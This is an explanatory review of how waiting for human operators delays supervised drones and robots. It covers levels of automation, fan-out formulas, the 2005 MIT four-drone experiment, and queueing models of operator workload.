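# Wait Time and Delay Costs in Human Supervision of Autonomous Systems

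## Supervised and autonomous control, and where time is lost

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes from time to time, while a machine does the continuous work. Engineers have built power stations, aircraft, factory robots, undersea vehicles and military drones around this arrangement. A fully autonomous machine does the same kind of work without asking anyone. One practical difference is that a supervised machine has to wait when it needs an answer from its operator, and during the wait a target may drive away or a fault may get worse. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) set out to measure and reduce this waiting in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a study for Boeing of one person supervising four simulated drones.

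The term "supervisory control" rests on an analogy with managing people. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain that a supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarise what happened for the supervisor. A computer can take the place of the staff. The paper's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing doors.

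Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer, broke the supervisor's job into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. On a drone surveillance flight, for example, the operator plans a route and a list of places to photograph, then teaches the plan to the drone's computer by entering it. During the flight, the operator monitors the drone for errors and failures, and intervenes when the drone has completed the plan or the computer needs help. Afterwards, the operator uses what they learned to plan the next flight better.

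These functions run at different speeds. In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, small adjustments during monitoring take little or no time, giving new instructions after an intervention takes longer, and applying lessons to the next plan takes longest. Intervention causes most of the waiting that matters. An operator who spends an hour planning tomorrow's flight usually delays nothing, but a drone that needs help in flight can do only what its existing instructions allow until the operator responds.

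A supervisor needs to attend to each machine only intermittently, so one person can look after several. An air traffic controller can handle many aircraft because the pilots do the flying. Drones could not yet be supervised this way when Mitchell and colleagues wrote. The Predator, a large armed drone, needed a crew of three at the controls and a much larger support staff. The aim was to reverse that ratio so that one operator supervised several aircraft.

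### Who acts, and what silence means

How much a machine must wait depends on how much authority it has. The usual measure of that authority is the ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
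| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then carries out the suggestion |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to |
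| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person |

At levels 1 to 4, a person has to make the choice and start the action, so the machine waits every time. Between levels 5 and 7, the computer's proposal may be the same, but the effect of the operator not responding changes.

Level 5 is management by consent, often called "human in the loop". The system acts only if the operator approves, so an operator who is busy, distracted or cut off blocks the action for as long as that lasts. This prevents wrong actions but also delays right ones.

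At Level 6, known as management by exception or "human on the loop", the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. The designer chooses the length of this veto window, which limits both the delay and the time a person has to spot a mistake. Operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system had about 15 seconds to veto during the war in Iraq, according to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. Patriot shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The operators had confusing displays and too little training, and they did not use the veto.

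At level 7, the machine acts without waiting for an answer, and the operator finds out afterwards. The operator can still correct the result if it is reversible, so this level suits a change of route far better than the release of a weapon.

Let *t* be the time an operator takes to respond and *W* the length of the veto window. For an action that goes ahead, the operator adds a delay of *t* at level 5, with no upper limit. At level 6 the delay is *W* if the operator says nothing, or *t* if the system allows early approval and the operator gives it. At level 7 it is zero. Shortening *W* brings level 6 closer to level 7, and the two are effectively the same when the window is too short for anyone to read the proposal.

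People do not always use the levels as designers intend. Mitchell and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruff and colleagues with two or four simulated drones, which at first found no significant difference in performance or workload between consent and exception. Under exception, the operators saw what the computer was about to do and did it themselves before the window ran out, which made level 6 close to level 5 in practice. A follow-up with four drones varied the length of the window, and shorter windows led to higher workload and worse performance. Mitchell and colleagues suspected that the operators either distrusted the recommendations or were not evaluating them properly. These explanations call for different remedies, but the operators' behaviour alone is not enough to determine which is correct.

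Different functions of a single drone can also sit at different levels of automation. Cummings and colleagues describe drone control as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight, the next steers it along its route, and the outermost manages the mission and the sensors. A drone might fly itself at level 10 and still need consent before it attacks anything. The order of the loops matters because an aircraft that has stopped flying cannot carry out a mission, and an operator who has to fly by hand has little attention left for anything else. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1999 Predator accident in Bosnia. The aircraft iced up, which added to its operators' work, and the wait for their input grew longer than the aircraft could tolerate. Mitchell and colleagues judge that automatic flight control could have prevented the accident.

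### One request and its delays

Suppose a drone on a surveillance route detects a vehicle that its instructions do not cover. The drone operates at level 5, so it needs approval before leaving the route to follow the vehicle. The request and the answer pass through six stages, each of which takes time.

| Delay | What takes the time | Does a fully autonomous drone pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and computing | The camera collects images; software recognises the vehicle and works out a proposal | Yes |
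| Communication link | Equipment encodes the request, and the signal travels to the control station | Only if it relies on a computer elsewhere |
| Noticing | The request sits on a screen until the operator sees it | No |
| Queueing | The operator finishes with another drone first | No |
| Deciding | The operator works out what is happening and chooses an answer | No, though it needs computing time to choose for itself |
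| Sending the command | The operator enters the answer, the link carries it back, and the drone begins to act on it | Only the last part |

Link delay is the delay most easily misattributed to the human operator. It occurs because the decision is made away from the vehicle, whether by a person or a computer. A drone that sends images to a computer on the ground and waits for instructions has link delay in both directions with no person involved, while a pilot in the cockpit has none. The delays an operator adds are noticing, queueing, deliberation and command entry.

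Noticing that a vehicle needs help can be the longest of these delays. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an operator who has not realised that help is needed can take anywhere from seconds to minutes to respond to an event. Part of the reason, as Sheridan and Hennessy note, is that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of every event at once, so the system ideally alerts the supervisor to conditions that may need attention.

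Operators take longer to decide when they distrust the machine. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that a supervisor without confidence in an automatic system may spend much additional time checking its low-level functions. The delay depends on how trustworthy the system seems to the operator, so an operator can spend more time checking a reliable drone with an opaque display than its error rate would justify. An operator who trusts the system too much checks too quickly and approves proposals that needed closer review.

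Mitchell and colleagues define wait time as the time a machine spends below acceptable performance because it has not yet received the human input it needs. They trace it to queues, the interaction itself, and the operator's loss of situation awareness (an understanding of what is happening and what comes next). Waiting for an answer does not always do harm, since a drone that requests input well before its deadline has slack, or spare time in which a delay has little or no effect.

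### Steering through a delay

Engineers had to deal with the link delay before the other delays were much of a concern. In the early 1960s they were considering mechanical arms in space that a person on Earth would control by hand. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) put the round trip for a signal between the Earth and the Moon, through a relay satellite, at five to six seconds. The operator sees the arm respond only after that time, plus any delay the equipment adds.

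Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, tested how delay affected a simple handling task. They found that, under certain circumstances, they could use measurements that did not depend on the delay to predict how long the delayed task would take. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, extended the work to more complex tasks. Most of his operators adopted a move-and-wait strategy without instruction, making a movement, stopping until the picture caught up, and then making the next one. An operator who instead keeps correcting while looking at an old picture corrects errors that earlier movements have already removed, and overshoots.

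The time that delay adds to a move-and-wait task can be estimated by counting the operator's stops. If a task takes *T* seconds without delay and the operator has to stop *N* times, each time for a delay of *d* seconds, the task takes roughly *T* + *N* × *d*. A 20-second task with six stops and a delay of 3.5 seconds would take about 41 seconds, more than half of it spent waiting. Precise work needs more stops, so delay slows it most.

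Ferrell's arm could only move in two directions and grasp, so Black repeated the test with a manipulator that copied the motions of the operator's arm and hand. He produced the delay by running one video tape through two recorders with their heads 26.25 inches apart, the first recording and the second playing back 3.5 seconds later. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits, and the final positioning took up a larger share of the total than it did without delay. With only three subjects, the exact figures carry little weight, but the pattern agrees with Ferrell's findings. The same problem arises in remote surgery, which motivated *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* (Korte, Nair and colleagues, 2014), a study of how delay affects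 people who guide a robot arm along a set path.

Sheridan recalls in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that by 1967, soon after the first delay experiments, researchers had shown that supervisory control offered a way around the problem. The operator sends a goal instead of a string of movements, and the remote machine uses its own sensors to make the small corrections. The link delay then applies once per instruction instead of once per correction. Sheridan adds that supervisory control also helps when the link has no delay, because a machine that is about to hit or drop something can react sooner than a distant person.

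Drones show both kinds of delay. When an operator flies one through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, the command and the returning picture must each travel up and down, which takes nearly half a second at the speed of light, before any processing. An aircraft moving at 40 metres a second covers almost 20 metres in that time, which is serious for someone trying to land it by hand. The same half second hardly matters to an operator deciding whether the drone should follow an unexpected vehicle, because noticing the request and thinking about it take much longer. Mitchell and colleagues draw the same contrast between direct steering, where the waits may be very short and come in rapid succession, and supervision, where a drone that needs a new mission can wait a long time for one answer.

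A faster link therefore does little for a supervised drone whose operator is looking at another screen. Giving the drone more authority shortens the wait further, but it also gives people fewer chances to stop a mistake. The Predator over Bosnia needed help sooner than its operators could give it. The Patriot operators had a chance to stop a mistake and let it pass, so giving people time to intervene does not guarantee that they will use it well. The remaining question is when supervision prevents enough errors to justify the wait.

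## Wait time and its three sources

How long a supervised machine waits depends partly on how often it needs help and how long the help takes. Neglect time (NT) is the time for which an operator can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is the time a person spends attending to one machine to restore or redirect it. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, in work on ground robots, used these two quantities to estimate fan-out (FO), the upper limit on how many machines one person can supervise:

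FO = NT/IT + 1

The formula describes an operator who attends to a team of machines in turn. After the operator has dealt with one machine, it runs unaided for NT seconds. Each interaction takes IT seconds, so the operator can deal with NT/IT other machines before the first needs help again, which makes NT/IT + 1 machines in total. If a drone can run alone for 240 seconds and each interaction takes 60 seconds, one person can supervise 240/60 + 1 = 5 drones. Enough added autonomy for each drone to run alone for 480 seconds would raise the limit to nine, as would a better display that cut each interaction to 30 seconds.

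Neglect time can end suddenly, as when an engine fails, or gradually. Mitchell and colleagues describe a robot whose slightly miscalibrated gyroscope takes it further off course the longer it travels. They consider gradual decline much harder for operators to correct because it can be too slow to notice. In both cases, the wait starts when performance falls below the threshold, even if the operator learns of it much later.

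The formula has no term for that delay. It assumes that the machines are alike and work independently, that the operator knows at once when one needs help, and that no two need help at the same time. Under these assumptions no machine ever waits, so five drones is an upper limit for an ideal operator.

### Adding the waits

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added wait time (WT) to the formula:

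FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

They divided waiting into three kinds, which broadly match the deciding, queueing and noticing stages of a drone's request for help.

An interaction wait occurs while the operator is working on the machine. The operator has to select the machine, remember or work out what it was doing, plan a solution and enter a command. The machine stays below standard until the command takes effect. If an operator changes a drone's route before the change is due, the interaction takes time but causes no wait.

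A queue wait occurs when the operator is busy with another machine. People can switch quickly between complex problems but solve them one at a time. If two drones stop at the same moment and the operator takes 60 seconds to help one, the other waits 60 seconds before its own interaction begins. A slow interaction therefore delays every machine waiting behind it.

An unnoticed wait occurs when the operator has lost situation awareness and does not realise that the machine needs help. Mitchell and colleagues describe a drone that sends a message that it can no longer release its weapons. If the operator misses the message, the drone continues a mission that it cannot complete, and does so until the operator notices the problem and sends it home. This wait can last longer than the others because it may continue even after the operator becomes free.

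In the revised formula, WT includes only queue waits and unnoticed waits, because IT already includes the interaction wait. Suppose each drone in the earlier example waits 60 seconds, in a queue or unnoticed, before the operator starts to help. The limit falls from five drones to 240/(60 + 60) + 1 = 3. If each drone is also below standard for 40 of the 60 seconds of interaction, those 40 seconds are wait time by definition, but adding them to the denominator would count them twice and give a limit of 2.5 drones. The 2005 report avoided this double counting by including all three waits in WT and then subtracting the interaction wait, which gives the same answer as the revised formula.

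The revised formula counts waiting as operator time, which is only partly true. An operator who has not noticed a stalled drone is still free to help another. In the example, a full cycle for one drone lasts 240 + 60 + 60 = 360 seconds and takes 60 seconds of the operator's time, so it would take six drones to keep the operator fully occupied. Each would then wait for at least one minute in every six, which may be unacceptable on a mission with deadlines. The formula gives a lower number of drones because it counts that minute as time the operator is busy. Cummings and Mitchell call the result a more conservative upper bound and do not intend it as an exact forecast.

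WT also depends on team size. Eight drones form a queue much more often than two do, and a larger team gives the operator more to keep track of. Neglect time is closer to a fixed property of the drone and its task. A wait measured with four drones therefore reflects how well an operator copes with four, and using it to predict the limit for other team sizes assumes that the wait would stay the same.

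### The MIT experiment

The measurements behind the revised formula come from the experiment in Mitchell and colleagues' 2005 report. Each participant supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air-defence targets. The drones flew themselves along planned routes to 19 targets in 30 minutes. At each target, a drone had 10 seconds to arm its weapon and then 20 seconds to fire, though it could also arm during the firing period. The original plan gave operators some slack by bringing each drone to its target 30 seconds early. A drone that reached an active target circled it until the operator or the automation took the next step. If the deadline passed, the drone kept circling until the operator sent it elsewhere.

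The participants were ten men and two women with an average age of 26. Nine were air force officers or in an officer training programme, and nine had some experience flying aircraft. None had operated a military drone. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to reach a minimum standard before the test.

Mitchell and colleagues assigned three people at random to each of four levels of automation, numbered here on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

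| Name | Level | What the operator had |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | A table of targets, deadlines and arrival times |
| Passive | 2 | The same information on a coloured timeline reaching 15 minutes ahead |
| Active | 4 | The timeline, with highlights on busy periods and suggested schedule changes |
| Super active | 6 | The timeline, and a computer that armed and fired unless the operator used a 30-second veto |

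Each operator completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven replanning events and one with 13. The order varied between operators. In a replanning event, a new target or danger zone might appear, or a drone might develop a fault and have to return to base. In the harder session, some events came in groups of two or three within a minute. Operators also had to answer questions from a simulated commander, though the drones took priority.

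The software recorded mouse clicks, drone positions and changes of status, and the researchers used these records and their own notes to reconstruct each session. They timed each wait from when a drone fell below standard, for instance by entering a danger zone, until the operator gave the command to correct the problem. They assumed that the operator was attending to whichever drone was selected on the screen. If the waiting drone was selected, they recorded an interaction wait. If the operator was busy with another drone and then moved promptly to the waiting one, they recorded a queue wait. They classified all other waits as unnoticed. They added a fixed 30 seconds of waiting for a missed target and 45 seconds for a missed damage assessment, which was a check on whether the weapon had worked.

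| Kind of wait | Mean per session | Standard deviation | Range | Share with 7 events | Share with 13 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 81.5 s | 57.6 s | 19–299 s | about 32% | about 17% |
| Queue | 35.0 s | 43.4 s | 0–182 s | 5% | 11% |
| Unnoticed | 263.7 s | 239.7 s | 10–831 s | 63% | 72% |

At least one drone was waiting for an average of 346 seconds per session, about a fifth of its length. This is less than the sum of the three means because the total counts overlapping waits once. Unnoticed waits happened less often than the others but lasted much longer. In one of the harder sessions, a drone circled a target for nearly five minutes before its operator realised that it had stopped following the plan.

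More automation shortened interaction waits, which were reliably shorter at the active and super active levels than at the manual and passive levels (p = 0.003 for automation level overall). The effect on queue waits was weaker. Unnoticed waits did not differ reliably between the four levels (p = 0.144), although in the harder sessions they were longer at the active level than at the super active level.

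The super active level produced the least unnoticed waiting and the active level the most. Mitchell and colleagues had expected the passive and active levels to produce the least, because they thought a moderate workload would keep people alert without overwhelming them. They attribute the result to the heavy load on all operators, which meant that any relief helped them keep track of the drones. Their model predicted the general trend for interaction and queue waits but failed for unnoticed waiting, which made up most of the wait time.

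Cummings and Mitchell then put the measurements from the harder sessions into both fan-out formulas. Including the waits reduced predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The 36% reduction was for the super active level, where the computer did all the arming and firing. Operators at this level still had to change routes, avoid danger zones and respond to new orders, and they could fail to notice when one of these was necessary. They waited less, but the level was still unsafe because they sometimes let the computer destroy targets that commanders had withdrawn.

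### Why schedule advice made the waiting worse

The active level added highlights and recommendations to the passive level's timeline, but in the harder sessions its operators had the lowest average score and the longest total wait. The difference in total wait was statistically significant when compared with the super active group, but not with the manual or passive groups.

The computer highlighted, up to 15 minutes ahead, periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and advised moving a target's deadline to spread out the work. The operator then had to request the delay, wait five seconds for an answer and, if the request was refused, decide whether to try again. For a request made *t* seconds before the deadline, the probability of approval was 1 − e^(−*t*/450), or about 86% at 15 minutes, 49% at five minutes and 12% at one minute. The operators knew that early requests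 were more likely to be approved but did not know the formula. Many kept trying until the last moment instead of giving up the target, which would have been better.

Approved delays also sometimes removed one busy period but created another, because moving one deadline usually changed when the drone would reach its later targets, and the computer's suggestions dealt with one conflict at a time. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the highlights led people to try to perfect the schedule for all four drones, which was too difficult in the time they had. While people worked on events many minutes away, drones that needed help immediately had to wait.

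The timeline also drew operators' eyes away from the map. People at the active and passive levels flew drones straight through danger zones that the map showed clearly. Or they tried to fire because the timeline showed that a target was due, even though the drone was circling a different one. Manual operators had to compare their table with a clock on the map screen. They developed a scanning routine like the one pilots learn, and the researchers saw their heads turn regularly between the table and the clock. Their workload was high, but they scored about as well as the passive group and requested delays only when they were about to miss a deadline.

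These observations make the explanation plausible, but they do not show that recommendations are harmful in general. An earlier study by Ruff and colleagues, with one, two and four simulated drones, found that management by consent gave better performance than manual control or management by exception. Mitchell and colleagues thought their result for the active level was probably specific to its design, which did not limit how many busy periods it could highlight or show how uncertain its predictions were. A version that highlighted only the next few minutes might have avoided much of the trouble, but the experiment did not include one.

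### How much weight the result can bear

Each level of automation had three people, so one unusually good or poor operator could change a group's average substantially. The standard deviation of unnoticed waiting was almost as large as its mean, and session totals ranged from ten seconds to nearly 14 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that the small sample limits how far the results generalise. The ranking of the four levels, and the 36% and 67% reductions calculated from it, are therefore weak evidence about other operators, even in the same simulation.

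The finding that unnoticed waits made up most of the total has somewhat better support. It held in both the easier and the harder sessions, and the proportions did not differ significantly between levels of automation. But all the data came from 12 non-experts. Mitchell and colleagues thought more training would reduce unnoticed waiting but that it would still be the largest component, though they did not test the second prediction. The simulation also ran about four times faster than a real mission while the operators thought at normal speed, so the waits in seconds do not apply directly to real operations.

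The classification method may have made the unnoticed share too large. The 2005 report counted a wait as unnoticed whenever it fitted neither of the other categories, so the figure could include waits by drones that an operator knew about and chose to leave. One operator became confused about a drone's route, gave up on its targets and concentrated on other drones, while the abandoned drone circled for more than seven minutes. Under the 2005 rule, that wait would count as unnoticed even if the operator was aware of it. It is longer than the average unnoticed total for a whole session. In 2008, Cummings and Mitchell described the same measurement more narrowly, as waits during which the operator was not engaged in any other task. The two descriptions would classify some waits differently, particularly when an operator was absorbed in one drone and neglected another.

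A separate measure of situation awareness could have settled how many of these waits were truly unnoticed. Mitchell and colleagues had one in the simulated commander's questions, which tested how well the operator understood the current situation and could predict what would happen next. The researchers dropped the answers, which did not match their own ratings of each operator's awareness. The ratings they kept used four indicators, including the time drones spent waiting at targets because of lost situation awareness and the number of targets missed for the same reason. A close match between those ratings and unnoticed waiting is unsurprising, because the ratings are partly based on that waiting.

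The same problem affects the link between waiting and performance. Unnoticed waits had a correlation of −0.894 with the mission score, where −1 would mean the score fell in a straight line as the wait grew. The correlation was −0.593 for queue waits and −0.255 for interaction waits, though the latter could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that unnoticed waiting matters far more than the other kinds.

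Part of the correlation between score and wait time comes from how the researchers calculated them. An operator who missed a target lost the points for destroying it, between 22.5 and 67.5 depending on its priority and difficulty, and the miss added 30 seconds of wait time. A missed damage assessment also lost points and added 45 seconds. Time in a danger zone counted as waiting until the operator planned a way out, and each enemy hit there took ten points off the score. Scores would therefore have fallen as wait time rose even if waiting had no other effect on the mission.

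The correlation also combines the easier and harder sessions. The harder sessions, with thirteen replanning events, would tend to increase waiting and lower scores even if neither caused the other. The 24 data points are not independent, because each of the 12 people contributed two sessions. Mitchell and colleagues say that the correlation does not prove that waiting caused the poor scores. A better test would remove the fixed additions for missed targets and assessments, and compare operators within sessions of the same difficulty.

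These objections apply less strongly to the difference between kinds of wait. A miss during an interaction or queue wait would also have lowered the score, yet those waits correlated less strongly with it. A reasonable explanation is that unnoticed waits were more often long enough to outlast a target's 30-second window. The data fit that explanation, but they do not show how much each extra second of waiting lowered the score.

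### What later models kept

Some of the same researchers later moved away from the fan-out formula. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme argue that neglect time and interaction time are useful but not detailed enough to predict much of what a vehicle does. An average interaction of 60 seconds could mean that every problem takes a minute, or that most take ten seconds and a few take several minutes. The second pattern would produce much longer queues, but the formula gives the same limit for both.

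Their model uses probabilities instead of the averages. It has four components: how a vehicle's state changes while the operator is helping it, how its state changes when left alone, the switching time between finishing with one vehicle and starting on another, and which vehicle the operator chooses. The researchers estimate all four from records of people at work. They then simulate the mission many times, drawing a switching time, a choice of vehicle and the effects of the interaction from the records at each step.

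They tested the model with 64 participants, who directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated vehicles to collect objects from a building before it blew up. Each mission lasted eight minutes. The model's average over 5,000 simulated missions matched the number of objects collected almost exactly. It slightly overestimated how many vehicles the larger teams would lose, which the researchers attribute to having too little data on operators' choices when they direct many vehicles. These were the same missions used to build the model, so matching them was an easier test than predicting new ones. However, *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008), a longer report on the same project, states that the model also made reasonably good predictions when the researchers changed the interface or the vehicles' autonomy.

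Crandall and Cummings found that measures of how vehicles behave with and without help predicted performance adequately only when combined with a measure of how operators divide their attention. A formula that uses only neglect time and interaction time has no such measure, which supports adding wait time. Crandall and colleagues treat wait times as one such measure, since long waits usually indicate slow switching or poor choices about which vehicle to help.

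The three-part division itself has much less support, because the later model neither uses nor tests it. The model's switching time combines working out which vehicle needs help with watching vehicles that are running normally. Crandall and colleagues explain that separating the two would require knowing what the operator intended. The same limitation affects the unnoticed waits in the MIT experiment. A record of clicks can show that an operator did not select a drone for two minutes, but not whether the operator missed the problem, saw it and postponed it, or was still trying to understand it.

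Interaction waits are also hard to divide. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure how long operators take to reorient themselves when they switch drones. Their software recorded when an operator selected a drone but could not detect when the operator had understood its situation. They suggested that physiological measurements or a more carefully designed scenario might identify that moment.

There is some direct evidence that operators miss vehicles that need help. In a follow-up study with 12 participants, Crandall and Cummings tried a display that highlighted which vehicle to help next. Eight participants preferred it to a version with no recommendations and one in which the computer chose the vehicle for them. Several said that it sometimes drew their attention to a vehicle they might otherwise have missed, even though the system already had a simpler visual alert. Their comments don't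 show how much waiting these missed vehicles cause.

The larger study also measured capacity directly, by comparing vehicle teams of different sizes. In sessions without decision support, the score (objects collected minus vehicles lost) was highest with four to six vehicles, and adding more appeared to reduce it. Operators could have avoided that decline by leaving the extra vehicles outside the building, but many did not recognise their limit. With eight vehicles, the average operator sent more than six into the building in the first minute, and operators often sent too many in again towards the end. In the last minute they rushed to bring vehicles out, often too late to save them.

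## How waiting grows with the operator's load

An operator with enough time to answer every request can still keep machines waiting, because requests arrive unevenly. Three may come in one minute after ten minutes with none. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, provides a way to estimate these waits. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes how US Navy researchers applied it to a simulated mission in which one person directs air, surface and underwater drones to defend an oil platform. They treated tasks as the customers, and the operator, the software and the vehicles as the servers.

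The simplest model has one operator who answers requests in the order they arrive. Requests come at random, independently of one another, at an average rate *a*. The time each one takes is also random, with many short answers and a few long ones, and a busy operator completes them at an average rate *m*. Utilisation, the share of the operator's time that tasks take up, is

u = a/m

and the mean wait before the operator starts on a request is

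mean wait = u/(m − a)

The second formula follows from counting the requests ahead of a new arrival. Each takes 1/*m* on average. This includes the one in progress, because with this kind of randomness the expected time remaining does not shrink as the operator works. The average number of requests present is the arrival rate *a* times the average time each one stays, which is the wait *w* plus 1/*m* for the answer. So *w* = *a*(*w* + 1/*m*)/*m*, and solving for *w* gives the formula.

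Suppose the operator reviews proposals that take 30 seconds each on average, so that the most they can handle is 120 an hour.

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 30 s |
| 84 | 70% | 70 s |
| 96 | 80% | 120 s |
| 108 | 90% | 270 s |
| 114 | 95% | 570 s |

Raising the load from 60 to 84 requests an hour adds 40 seconds to the mean wait, and raising it from 84 to 108 adds another 200 seconds. At 120 an hour, the queue keeps growing. If every review took exactly 30 seconds instead of varying in length, each wait in the table would be half as long.

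### Where real queues differ

The formula overstates the wait for a small fleet under heavy load because it assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue becomes. In a fixed fleet, a machine that is already waiting usually does not send another request. With five machines, a new request can have at most four ahead of it, so with 30-second reviews the mean wait cannot exceed 120 seconds. The queue is that long only when the whole fleet has stopped working.

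Bursts have the opposite effect. Requests often arrive together because they share a cause, such as bad weather or a lost satellite link. Suppose ten machines all request a review at the same moment, once an hour. Each review takes 30 seconds, or five minutes in total, so utilisation is only 8%. The formula gives a mean wait of less than three seconds, but the true mean is 135 seconds, and the last machine waits 270.

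The formula also uses a fixed operator speed, but people slow down as they tire. At 108 requests an hour, an operator who slows from 30 to 33 seconds per review goes from 90% to 99% utilisation, and the predicted mean wait rises from four and a half minutes to about 54. The queue would take far longer than one shift to reach that average, but the operator still has almost no room to slow down. Repeated requests also add to the load. If one answer in ten fails to resolve the machine's problem and it has to ask again, an operator at 90% utilisation goes to 100%. Some operators may hurry rather than slow down, which shortens the queue but makes their reviews worse.

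Operators can also choose which request to answer first. Answering urgent requests first shortens the wait for the machines for which delay does the most harm. If urgent requests take as long to answer as the rest, the other machines wait longer and the total waiting time stays the same. Answering the quickest requests first reduces the average wait, but a machine with a complicated problem may then wait a very long time.

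### Busy operators also notice later

Researchers who study operator workload often use 70% utilisation as a rule of thumb for the level above which performance declines. The queue formula does not explain this threshold, since the waits it predicts rise smoothly through 70%. A threshold there would have to come from the operator, who also does work that utilisation may not count. At 70%, tasks leave 18 seconds in each minute for looking over the other machines, remembering what each was doing and recovering from interruptions. The right figure probably varies with how much watching a job requires, so 70% is a warning level rather than a strict safety limit.

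Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2011), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, ran an experiment in which 74 participants supervised a simulated team of different kinds of unmanned vehicle. They measured workload as the share of time an operator was busy, and estimated how long vehicles waited because the operator was slow to turn to them. These waits were longer when operators were busier.

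A busier operator therefore delays a drone twice, first by taking longer to notice its problem and then by taking longer to finish with other drones. The queue formula covers only the second delay, but in Mitchell and colleagues' 2005 experiment with four drones, the first added up to far more time. An automatic alert can shorten the first delay, but it doesn't give the operator more time to deal with the second.

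The association does not prove that being busy caused the slow attention. A less skilled operator might overlook more and also take longer over each task, and so be busier. But when Donmez and colleagues added the relation between utilisation and waiting to a simulation of the whole system, the simulation reproduced their data more accurately and gave better predictions for teams with a different mix of vehicles.

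### What spare capacity buys

A lighter load should shorten both delays. If the operator at 90% utilisation divides the requests equally with a colleague, each is busy 45% of the time, and the mean wait falls from 270 seconds to about 25. If they instead share one queue and whoever is free takes the next request, the mean wait falls to about eight seconds. Either way, the employer pays two people who each have no request to answer for more than half of their time.

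In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo tested whether that time is useful. They had 48 people carry out a simulated search for explosives, 16 alone and 32 in pairs. Some had six robots that looked for bombs inside buildings, and others had those six plus eight that swept the ground outside for mines. In the task with both kinds of robot, people in pairs reported 27% less time pressure than people working alone and answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander. Each person in a pair also controlled over 35% fewer robots.

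The second person added little to the search for mines. A pair found about 30 mines, compared with 28 for a person alone. Whetten and colleagues attribute this to the task, since most of the mines lay near the entrances to buildings and the rest were harder to find and less important. The pairs had attention to spare but little use for it in this part of the mission.

The researchers built a second simulation, this time with simulated operators, to find out how much spare attention could improve performance in a task where extra attention helped. A robot's performance rose steadily while an operator was helping it and fell steadily while it ran alone. An operator with no spare time could return to each robot only when its performance had fallen to the minimum acceptable level. An operator with spare time could return earlier and keep performance well above the minimum.

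Each robot needed help a tenth of the time, so one operator could manage at most ten. Total performance was highest with five robots, which left half of the operator's capacity free. Two operators with five robots each did better than one operator with ten, even after a 20% deduction for coordination.

The researchers state that the 50% figure depends on the settings of their model, which leaves out errors and the cost of switching between robots, so it is a poor basis for staffing a control room. The result supports the weaker claim that a team at its maximum fan-out can accomplish less than a smaller team. In this model, the smaller team's gain comes from helping robots early, and shorter queues would be a further benefit.

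### Machines that decide not to wait

A machine can also reduce the operator's load by not asking. Queueing theorists use the term balking for a customer who sees a long line and does not join it. In a basic version of the theory, getting help is worth *R*, each unit of waiting time costs *C*, and there are *n* requests ahead, each of which takes 1/*m* on average. Joining is worthwhile if

R − nC/m ≥ 0

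If help is worth five minutes of a machine's time and each answer takes 30 seconds, the machine should join the queue when there are up to ten requests ahead of it and otherwise continue without help.

This rule doesn't account for what may go wrong when the machine carries on. Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, trained simulated robots to consider that risk. Five boats had to visit 30 locations to monitor water quality, with a simulated operator to help them. A boat that did not ask for help had a 90% chance of failing if its battery was low, 40% if it was crossing a dangerous area and 20% if it was about to lose its connection. If the boats always asked, requests would arrive at an average rate of 0.25 per unit of time and the operator could handle 0.27, a utilisation of about 93%.

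The boats learned by trial and error over more than 4,000 practice runs of 20 events each. The reward for joining the queue fell as the queue grew. A boat that carried on alone earned a small reward if it succeeded and a penalty if it failed. The researchers then tested the trained boats on 30 missions and compared them with boats that always joined the queue and took their turn.

The best version cut total idle time by up to 68%. Its boats received a count of how many others were waiting, and on average they waited 40% less than boats trained without that count. In further tests, the boats tolerated considerable errors in the assumed rates of requests and answers.

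In this simulation, the only harm from a failure was that the operator took longer to fix the boat than if it had asked for help. Raeissi and Farinelli say this is why their approach is acceptable. If a failed boat could sink or hit a swimmer, the same 68% saving might not justify the risk. The simulated operator also never became tired or overlooked a request. The experiment shows that machines can learn when a queue is too long to be worth joining, but that limit depends on how serious a failure would be.

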